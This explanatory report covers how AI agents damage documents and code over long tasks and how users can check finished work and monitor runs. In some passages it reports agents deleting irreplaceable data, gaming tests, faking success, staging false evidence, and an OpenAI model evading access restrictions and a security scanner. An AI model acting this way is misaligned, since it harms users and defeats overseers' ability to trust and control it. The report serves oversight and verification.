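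### Results after 20 interactions

Each run had ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows the average score for seven of the 19 models. The last column gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had removed the same share of the remaining content as the first did.

| Model | After 2 | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
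| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | below 0.1% |

A short trial can be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and nearly 16 points apart after 20.

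Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions, the standard Laban and colleagues set for calling a model ready for a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose, so an agent's record on code is a poor guide to how safely it will edit a contract or a report.

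Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Claude Opus 4.6's. About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no such drop. The weakest models mostly deleted content, but deletion explained only 22 to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models. The rest was content that remained but was wrong, which is harder to spot.

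Larger documents were damaged more. In a separate test with five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 interactions on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%.

When four GPT models worked as agents that could read files, write files and run Python, their final scores were 3 to 9 points lower than when they simply wrote out the new documents. However, the harness had no command for replacing a single passage. A model had to overwrite the whole file or write a program to change it, and GPT 5.4 wrote out files directly in about half of its edits. The result is weak evidence about harnesses with good editing tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* similarly warns that the simple harness does not represent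 products built for particular kinds of work.

### Whether the losses compound

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but the average losses add up and slow down. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip. At a constant rate, it would have kept

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or about 56% after ten, yet it kept 71.5%. The first round trip removed 5.7% of the content, the fifth removed 3.2% of what was left, and the tenth removed 0.8%. In a longer test with 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 was still losing content at the end, when its score was 58.7%.

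Part of the slowdown comes from the experiment's design. The document sets average about seven pairs of edits, so the last few round trips often repeated earlier edits, and repetition does less damage. In another test, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1% after 20 interactions when it repeated one pair of edits, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. Someone who asks for 20 different changes might see larger losses than the main results suggest.

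The losses were already slowing over the first five round trips, which repetition can't explain. A likely reason is that some documents are much easier to damage than others and lose most of their content early, just as agents tend to fail hard tasks first. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a drop of at least 10 points. If every run had faced that same risk in each round trip, about 78% would have had such a drop by the tenth, but only 55% did.

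The effect of document size doesn't show compounding either. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. Ten equal losses of 0.7 points would have added up to 7, nearly twice the actual loss, though the researchers call this a snowball effect.

One error may still sometimes lead to another. For example, if the model deletes a category from the ledger, it may be unable to follow a later instruction to sort by category. The averages can't show how often that happens.

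### Clear instructions and the limits of the method

The losses in DELEGATE-52 are mistakes in following clear instructions, not wrong guesses about unclear ones. The researchers meant each instruction to specify the edit fully, and they excluded requests with many valid results, such as improving the writing style. When every model they tried did badly on an edit, they checked the instruction and rewrote or deleted it if it was at fault. They left out details that any competent practitioner would know, so a few failures may involve an unstated convention, but a clarifying question would not have saved most of the lost content. A user who gives vague instructions risks both kinds of error.

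An AI judge also reviewed 12,409 steps and found that the model had attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of them.

Round-trip scores measure how well content survives rather than how well the model did what the user wanted. They can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage, and they can miss a bad edit that is easy to reverse. For example, if a model splitting a ledger by category files a payment for pizza under travel, merging the files by date may still restore the ledger perfectly.

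The edits were also harder than much everyday work. Half of the interactions only undid the previous one, and the researchers required edits that reshaped existing content instead of just adding to it. An agent that corrects a few sentences would probably do less damage per edit. But many real documents are far longer than 5,000 tokens. In a follow-up, Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that checks and specialised tools can reduce the damage.

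The newest model in the study dates from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% (GPT 4o) to 71.5% (GPT 5.4) in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

### Agents that extend their own code

Python files suffered little damage when models changed them and then reversed the changes. But software under development keeps growing, and an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation.

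In one problem, the agent builds a program that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must recognise patterns in the code's structure, the fourth must fix what it finds, and the fifth must also handle Go, Rust and Java. If the agent wrote the first version as though it would only ever search Python, it has to rewrite much of the program for the second version and again for the fifth. The first specification left that choice open, so the agent's decision resembles a silent assumption, although the agent couldn't have looked up the later requirements.

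Hidden tests check the program at every checkpoint, and they include all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. They calculate the complexity of a function as

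complexity = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

The number of independent paths depends mainly on how many decisions, such as "if" statements, the function contains. A function with more than ten paths counts as overly complicated. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, for a total of 200. Erosion is 50% because the large function accounts for half of the program's complexity.

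None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The table adds three later models from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, using the highest-ranked run of each. The first three columns give the share of checkpoints at which the program passed the named tests.

| | All tests, old and new | All new tests | Core new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
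| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| 473 public code projects | – | – | – | 34% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all tests at only three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT 5.5 did. Its code was less verbose than the average public project's but still had much more of its complexity in large functions.

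Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. The other new tests include edge cases that the agent has to infer, so the large gap between the two columns reflects missing detail in the specification as well as ordinary mistakes. Unlike DELEGATE-52, SlopCodeBench therefore doesn't isolate mistakes made on clear instructions.

The share of checkpoints at which the code passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model had added nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of writing one helper function for all of them.

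The worsening code may explain the falling test results, but later checkpoints may also be harder. The study did not give agents a clean version of the program at a late checkpoint, so it can't separate the two causes. Agents that crashed scored zero for the rest of the problem, which also lowered later results.

Human projects deteriorated less often. Erosion rose in 53% of these public projects, and the typical increase between sampled changes was about a fifth of the agents' average increase per checkpoint. The comparison of increases is rough because a checkpoint adds a set of features, while a change to a public project can be tiny.

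Instructions about quality made the code cleaner from the start but usually didn't stop its quality from declining. When a prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for a written plan first had a similar effect. A user who wants an agent to maintain a program for months may accept that tradeoff, but it makes little sense for a script they will run once.

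### Smaller edits and fewer files

Telling the agent to change only the passage that needs changing protects the rest of the file, because the agent doesn't have to reproduce it. Models asked to edit a text often change much more than a person would. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared edits to the same set of essays and found that gpt-5-mini altered the mix of words nearly three times as much as human editors did.

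*LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that finds the parts of a document affected by a change and edits only those. Across six models, it kept documents 74 to 80% consistent, while rewriting the whole document mostly gave 40 to 65%. It also used about 88% fewer tokens. The gain may come partly from finding the related passages, not only from making smaller edits.

*PatchWrite* (2026) adds a safeguard to small edits of scientific papers. After each edit, a program checks that the paper still compiles and that its evidence is intact, and restores the previous version if either check fails. Readers compared 16 pairs of papers and, when the facts had to stay the same, always preferred the version with small edits. The test used short articles and one model, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

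Small edits can make code worse over time. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this erosion to agents that keep patching new logic into existing functions. If a program will keep growing, the user could therefore ask the agent to reorganise the code occasionally, as a separate job that must not change what the program does. SlopCodeBench didn't test this remedy.

The user can also give the agent less material. The DELEGATE-52 results on document size and unneeded files suggest putting only the relevant files in the working folder and, where possible, splitting a long document into sections before the job starts. An agent that only has to redraw a chart in the sales report doesn't need the text of the other chapters.

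### Copies and version history

Version control software such as Git saves versions of a set of files and lets the user return to any of them. The agent should save a version before its first change and after each finished part of the job, with a short note on what it changed. The user should also keep a copy that the agent can't alter, since an agent that can run commands may be able to delete the saved versions.

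Even capable models can lose a file they should have kept. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 downloaded a PDF as requested but overwrote or failed to preserve an existing summary.

No study cited here compares agents with and without version control, but the pattern of damage in DELEGATE-52 is a good argument for it. GPT 5.4's score drops totaled 32.7 points per run on average, with 26.4 of those points coming from drops of at least 10 points. If someone had noticed each large drop and gone back to the previous version, the remaining drops would have totaled about 6 points. This is a best case, because it assumes the agent then makes the edit correctly.

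Some evidence disappears once the agent edits a file, so the agent has to save it first. In a task from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and provide screenshots from before and after the repair. Claude Code changed the spreadsheet before taking all the "before" screenshots and scored 0.45. The paper's own harness, which kept the missing screenshots on a list of open requirements, scored 0.87. This is a single example, chosen by the harness's developers.

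### Comparing what should have stayed the same

Saved versions help only if someone notices the damage. A comparison tool, often called a diff, lists every line that differs between two versions. If the user asked for a new heading and the tool shows changes in a table, something went wrong. Comparing versions works best after small edits, because after a complete rewrite the tool marks almost everything as changed.

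When an edit moves content, the user can check quantities that should stay the same. After an agent splits the Hack Club ledger by category, the new files together should have the same number of entries and the same total amount as the original. A missing payment would change the number of entries. A wrong amount would not, but it would usually change the total, unless two errors cancel out. Matching every entry against the original by date, payee and amount is more reliable, and a short program can do it in seconds.

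*DocOps* (2026) found that agents often lost track of hidden sheets or made plausible-looking edits that broke formulas, validation rules, bookmarks or protected content elsewhere in the file. Comparing printed pages would miss most of this damage, so the check has to read the file itself. Asking another model whether two versions match is a weak substitute, because GPT 5.4's ratings agreed poorly with the specialised programs in DELEGATE-52.

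A user can also use the round trip to check an edit by having the agent reverse it on a copy, in a new session, and comparing the result with the original. A mismatch shows where to look for errors, though the reversal may have caused it rather than the edit.

### Shorter stretches between checks

Frequent checks reduce the work lost to a mistake, though they don't make the agent more careful. Suppose an agent makes ten edits that build on each other, and one of them is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. If the user checks only at the end, they will have to redo an average of 5.5 edits, counting the wrong one and everything after it. If they check after every second edit, the average falls to 1.5.

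How often the user checks the work should depend on the file and the edit. Checking after every edit makes sense for long prose documents and for instructions to split, merge or reclassify content, which were among the harder operations in DELEGATE-52. For small changes to Python code with good tests, the user can let the agent work longer between checks.

Repairs also need checking, because they can break work that was correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) asked coding agents to fix earlier failures. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of the failures in one round when the request named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when the request only rejected the work. But in rounds with named tests, Claude Opus 5.5 broke a test that should have kept passing 12.0% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 12.2% of the time. A user who finds a wrong total in a sales report should tell the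 agent which figure is wrong and, after the correction, compare the rest of the report with the previous version.

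## Checking a finished run and finding its first mistake

Suppose the agent says the sales report is finished. The charts are in place, the agent's own checks have passed, and its last message summarises the work. The user now has to decide whether to send the report out.

### What the end of a run reveals

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. In computer use, the last step of a failed run was correct about as often as any other step, so reading it was almost no help in detecting the failure. In software repair, the last step was wrong about seven times as often as an average step, but someone who read only that step would still have missed most failures.

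A passing test is better evidence that a run succeeded than a tidy ending, but it often covers only part of the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because of weak tests, poor formatting or low overall quality.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these runs, 34.4% broke a requirement of their task. Counting those runs as failures lowered the share of all attempts that were solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier version. When the file came out too large, Gemini 3.1 Pro's program cut off the end, which made the file invalid.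 The file still passed because the benchmark's test compared only the two sizes.

The 34.4% rate depends heavily on one benchmark, DeepSWE, which supplied 2,848 of the runs and had a rate of 43.5%. The rate was 18.6% across the other four benchmarks and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. An AI model audited the runs, but it had to back each rejection with a test that the benchmark's reference solution passed and the agent's work failed.

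### Harm in runs that solved the task

An agent can also do everything the user asked while damaging something else. In one run collected by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

An AI judge found 65 unsafe actions in the 2,518 runs, most often overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) or destroying databases (13). It judged that none was necessary for the task and that 75% were irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The step labels would not have exposed 54% of the actions, which were on steps labelled correct. A step counted as wrong only if it led away from a solution, so deleting someone's experiment to free disk space could count as correct. A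 keyword search alone would have missed 77% of the actions.

Such harm was rare in solved runs. Two AI judges each audited the 1,151 solved runs. One found an irreversible, destructive action in three of them, and the other found one in 14. At those rates, someone who received 100 solved jobs would have a 23 to 71% chance of getting at least one that involved such an action. Rates in real use could be higher or lower, since these agents worked in test environments with files that nobody needed.

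Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test.

### A procedure for checking finished work

The user can check the sales report in five steps. No study cited here tested the whole sequence, but several support parts of it.

1. Write down what the report has to do, starting from its purpose instead of the request. If managers will use it to plan by the fiscal quarter, it must cover April to June whatever the request said. The user should finish this list before reading the agent's summary, which could steer them towards the agent's interpretation. Yao and colleagues had their auditing agent make a similar list, with a note on whether the existing tests covered each requirement. But that agent worked from the task's text and the project, so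 it could not add a purpose that neither of them revealed.

2. Test each requirement with a case that would come out differently if the work were wrong. A large order from April is a good test of the dates, because it belongs in a report on the fiscal quarter and not in one on January to March. Yao and colleagues also ran the benchmarks' tests on the untouched project, since a test that passes before the agent has done anything reveals nothing about its work. When a test fails, the agent is not always at fault. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) distinguishes tests that misread the specification, specifications that are incomplete or misleading, and tests that never ran properly.

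3. Compare the result with a source that the agent did not produce, such as the finance team's total for the quarter. For a program, the source could be a second version by an agent that receives the requirements but never the first program. Agreement between the two is useful but not conclusive. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

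4. Look at everything that should have stayed the same. The user should compare the files and the database with the saved versions, including parts that had nothing to do with the task. The safety audit suggests also looking for deleted files, stopped programs and removed software. For a heavily edited document, the user can have another session reverse the edits on a copy.

5. Read the agent's assumptions and compare them with the list from step one. An assumption that contradicts the list is an error. An assumption about something missing from the list may point to a requirement that the user forgot. If the agent left no record of its assumptions, a second agent can extract one from the request and the finished work.

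A user with only ten minutes should probably write the list and compare the main total with the finance team's figure, because a wrong period or source would spoil most of the report. If the agent could change or delete something irreplaceable, the user should do step four first.

### Tests that share the agent's misreading

An agent's tests of its own work can miss errors that come from misreading the instructions, though relying on those tests would be much easier. An agent that has wrongly read "first quarter" as January to March will probably test that every order falls between 1 January and 31 March. The test will pass because the report uses the same wrong dates.

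*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much a tester depends on knowing the requirements. A model first wrote a small program from a short request. In one task, the program had to turn a range such as "2-5" into the list 2, 3, 4, 5, but the request did not cover inputs such as "1-2-3". A second model then wrote tests, and the first model used the failures to repair its program. Some testers received only the request and a reminder to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Others received a full list of rules and wrote one test for each. Both groups wrote the same number of tests, and the researchers evaluated the repaired programs with a separate set of hand-written tests.

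With the rules, the programs ended up correct 38 percentage points more often. The testers that had the rules never rejected a correct program, while the others rejected 33% of them. A further comparison used 30 faulty programs:

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| The request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
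| The rules as a checklist, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

Writing more tests did not make up for the missing rules, as even eight sets of tests combined caught far fewer faults than one set based on the rules. This result is partly due to the study's design, because the final judgment covered rules that the request had left out, and a tester without them had to guess. On eight tasks that were difficult because of the algorithm rather than unstated rules, giving the tester the rules made no difference. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent's own tests cannot fill the gaps in a request, but it provides little evidence about tests of clear instructions.

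Haeri and Ghelichi also hid the program from the tester, because a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. Yao and colleagues, however, found that tests written in advance for each task caught only 13.4% of the runs that the full audit rejected. Adding tests based on close inspection of a few runs raised this to 72.4%. The two approaches are compatible as long as the tester uses the finished work to decide where to look for faults and takes the right answer from the requirements.

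### Luu's comparison of testing techniques

Even with a detailed specification, agents often write tests that miss their own mistakes. *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, published by the programmer Dan Luu in September 2026, examined whether naming a testing technique would help. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol under the Codex harness had to implement Zstandard, a data compression format, in Rust. As in an earlier comparison by Luu, they received the published specification and its corrections, but had no internet access and could not see the tests.

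Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool. Another four versions supplied a "skill", a file of longer instructions that the agent can open. Each version ran 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a very high effort setting, for a total of about 4,800 runs. Luu compared each version's share of runs that passed every hidden test.

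No version did much better than the rest, and agents with no advice on testing did well above average. Most of the other agents followed their instructions only superficially.

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing (give two implementations the same inputs and compare the results) | 135 runs did something of the kind, but none built two full implementations |
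| Test-driven development (write the tests before the code) | 67 runs had a failing test before most of the code existed, compared with none by default |
| QuickCheck (a tool that checks general properties on random inputs) | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Fuzzing (feed the program random inputs) | 10 runs used random inputs with a realistic structure, and about half of these found real bugs |
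| Audit the code after writing it | 152 runs did an audit, and 151 reported a problem and changed something |

Agents that used test-driven development wrote about twice as many tests as usual but produced fewer correct programs than average. Differential testing had the third-worst result. Where it might have caught a bug, the agents put the same bug in both versions. Audits also often repeated the original mistake, and agents told to do them did about as well overall as agents given no instruction. The 42 runs in which a separate agent did the audit did worse, but Luu notes that agents may have called in help when the work was already going badly.

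Many of the agents' tests would have passed even if the program was wrong. Zstandard requires a program to read some bits in reverse order, which agents often forgot. They then tested their programs on palindromes, such as 1001, which are the same in both directions. Another feature splits data into four streams, and agents tested it with four identical ones, so a program that mixed up the streams still passed. Similarly, a user who checks a sales report's dates against a region that sold equal amounts in both quarters can't tell whether the report used the wrong quarter.

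A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes had the best score. In it, Luu told agents to think of likely mistakes and alternative readings before writing any code, and then to choose a test on which those readings would give different results. Agents didn't always choose such a test. One correctly identified the reversed bits as a risk, derived the rule again independently, and audited its code, but it tested the code on a palindrome, which can't reveal a reversal because it reads the same in both directions.

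Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking, because results varied a lot by chance. One popular skill scored almost as well as no advice, but this was partly because the seven agents that never opened it all succeeded. Agents used the techniques just as poorly on a different job involving the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per version. Both jobs had detailed specifications, so most of these errors were probably slips and misreadings of clear instructions. An agent given a vague request would probably make those errors and wrong guesses as well.

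Agents can also produce false evidence about their work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and supplied a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the claim was false. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. In Luu's experience, false reports become rarer when several independent agents try to reproduce a bug and review the recorded evidence, though Luu gives no measurements.

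### How well models locate the first mistake

If a check fails, the user needs to know where the run first went wrong, since they may have to discard all the later work that depends on the mistake. Reading hundreds of steps takes hours, so the user may want a model to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the task, the full trajectory and a definition of a mistake, then asked for the number of the first wrong step or confirmation that there was none. The table shows the results for the software and computer-use runs in their benchmark, TRAVERSE. The false-alarm rates are estimated from the published precision and recall scores.

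| Model | Software: exact step found | Software: runs with a mistake caught | Software: false alarms | Computer use: exact step found | Computer use: runs with a mistake caught | Computer use: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 71% | 48% | 29.9% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 62% | 34% | 32.2% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 32% | 17% | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |
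| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82% | 55% | 32.3% | 98% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 66% | 39% | 27.7% | 92% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 74% | 54% | 22.7% | 84% | 62% |

The best model found the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs that had one and 32.3% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in 49% of software runs and 54% of computer-use runs. A user could start reading around the step the model picks, but would need to look further about half the time. Models did better on scientific runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time, but those runs were much shorter and only 38 contained a mistake.

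The models also made errors when they only had to decide whether a run contained a mistake. In software repair, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the runs with mistakes, and GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in more than half of the runs in which the annotators had marked none. Some of those reports may have been justified, because a run can fail gradually without any single step that the annotators would mark as wrong.

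Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a mistake is far easier than locating it. They base this on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. The best F1 scores were 69.9% in software and 88.2% in computer use, but a program that flagged every run would have scored about 68% and 86%. Five of the six models scored below that baseline in software. The computer-use score is high mostly because three quarters of those runs contained a mistake.

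These figures are for models available by mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. For now, a model's approval of a long trajectory isn't a reason to skip the other checks.

### Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained a verifier, Scout, from a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. They started with 2,416 software and computer-use runs in which every step was labelled correct or wrong. The labels did not explain why a step was wrong, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation for each run with the labels in view. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched all the labels. They trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 of the runs, then trained it further on the same runs by having it write its own analyses and rewarding accurate ones.

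The choice of reward mattered because more than 90% of the steps were correct. If Scout had been rewarded only when all its verdicts were right, it would have had almost nothing to learn from, since one wrong verdict in a long run would cancel the whole reward. The researchers therefore used two recalls. *R<sub>c</sub>* is the share of correct steps that Scout marks correct, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the share of wrong steps that it marks wrong. The table gives an example with 30 steps, three of them wrong.

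| Scout's verdicts | *R<sub>c</sub>* | *R<sub>i</sub>* | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two of the three wrong steps found, three correct steps flagged | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, Scout could earn half the reward for approving every step without reading it. With the product, it earns nothing unless it both catches a real mistake and leaves some correct steps alone. For a run that contains a mistake, the full reward is

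reward = 0.7 × *R<sub>c</sub>* × *R<sub>i</sub>* + 0.3 × *v*

where *v* is 1 if Scout correctly decides that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second term gives an untrained Scout some reward before it can find the right step. If the run contains no mistake, the researchers replace the product with 1 when Scout approves every step and 0 when it flags any.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models. They also used Scout to choose among finished attempts at the same task, with five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and about three on SWE-bench Verified.

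| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash picks | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro picks | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout picks | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large but amounts to only seven or eight of 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs were also terminal tasks, which may have helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 76.8% of the time, and the attempts Scout chose succeeded only 1.2 points more often. On scientific tasks, which were not in its training data, Scout raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

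Choosing among attempts is a good use for an imperfect verifier, because a poor choice still leaves the user with an ordinary attempt. But the user has to pay for several runs, and Scout can't pick a correct one if they all failed.

### Requirements that nobody gave the verifier

Suppose the request for the sales report doesn't mention fiscal quarters, and five agents each write a report. If all five reports cover January to March, Scout can only choose the best of them. Even if one covers April to June, Scout has no basis for preferring it. Its training doesn't help here, because the training labels marked reasonable guesses as correct steps.

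Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this problem from what they call the evaluation gap, in which a check accepts work that breaks a stated requirement. Better tests narrow that gap and a formal proof can close it, but neither helps with an unstated requirement. In one of their examples, an AI optimiser had to balance the work among the parts of a large model, and it improved its score by sending no work to some of them. The stated goal did not require every part to receive work, so a verifier that checked only that goal could have approved the result.

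Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if they all read the same documents. The audit by Yao and colleagues has a related limit. When most models skip a requirement that the task does not state, the researchers attribute this to the wording and don't reject the work. This is fair to the agents, but the researchers acknowledge that models can share a misreading, so a mistake they have in common can pass the audit.

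The missing information has to come from someone who knows the purpose of the work, or from what happens when people use the result. Before sending the sales report to everyone, the user could show it to one manager who plans by the quarter. If that manager asks where June is, the user should correct the report and add the dates to the request and the checklist, so the next run and check include them.

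## Watching a run while it is under way

A check on finished work catches errors only after the agent has done every step. If a monitor flagged the January start date at step two of the sales report, the agent would have to redo one query instead of thirty steps. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same reason for supervising agents while they work.

### What a monitor can read

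| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal in the sales report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | A command that deletes a table | A departure made up of acceptable steps |
| The whole trajectory | A query for January after the user asked for April to June | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| The written reasoning | "The user didn't say which quarter, so I'll use January to March" | Any choice the model makes without writing about it |
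| The state of the files | Returned orders still in a table that the agent claims to have cleaned | The reason for a change, and effects elsewhere, such as a sent email |

Of these, only the written reasoning can expose a silent assumption before the agent acts on it. The files are the best evidence of what the agent has done, but they show a change only after the agent has made it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts about such methods for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The paper's list also includes activations (the numbers inside a model as it computes) and messages between agents. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions and using safeguards, such as blocking suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm.

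### Drift and deliberate evasion

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Drift is mostly a kind of mistake. An agent that has misread or lost an instruction departs from the request without meaning to, so it has no reason to hide what it does. In deliberate evasion, the agent recognises that a rule or safeguard is in its way and works around it. A monitor that reliably catches drift may still miss deliberate evasion.

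Both occurred in the incidents that OpenAI described on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company was testing an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on outside access to do so.

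Posting to the wrong place broke a clear instruction, because the word "only" should have settled the conflict. Getting past the restrictions was more serious, and a second incident was plainly evasion. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security scanner that had blocked it. It said openly that it was doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

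OpenAI paused access to the model. Its models retained instructions less well on long runs, so the company trained this one to retain them better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

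To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. It didn't publish the rate at which the safeguards caught misaligned actions or the rate at which the monitor interrupted sound work. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, which makes the comparison less exact. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but a user with a long calculation running there might have disagreed with the low severity rating.

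OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. By then it had changed both the model and the safeguards, so this record can't show how much the monitor contributed.

### Advice during software repairs

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, published detailed measurements for a monitor aimed at ordinary drift. Their system, LivePlan, watches agents that repair software. The agent's instructions tell it to find the fault, reproduce it, edit the code and test the repair. LivePlan then works as follows:

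1. The agent proposes an action, and LivePlan holds it back for a moment.
2. LivePlan adds the action to two records of the run. One is a map of the agent's thoughts and actions, on which a return to an earlier action appears as a loop. The other lists the phases of the work in order.
3. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, check the records for ten signals. Five are serious: editing before finding the fault, finishing without a repair, submitting an untested repair, and going in circles in either thought or action. The milder five are repeating an earlier action and spending more than seven steps in a row on any one of the four phases.
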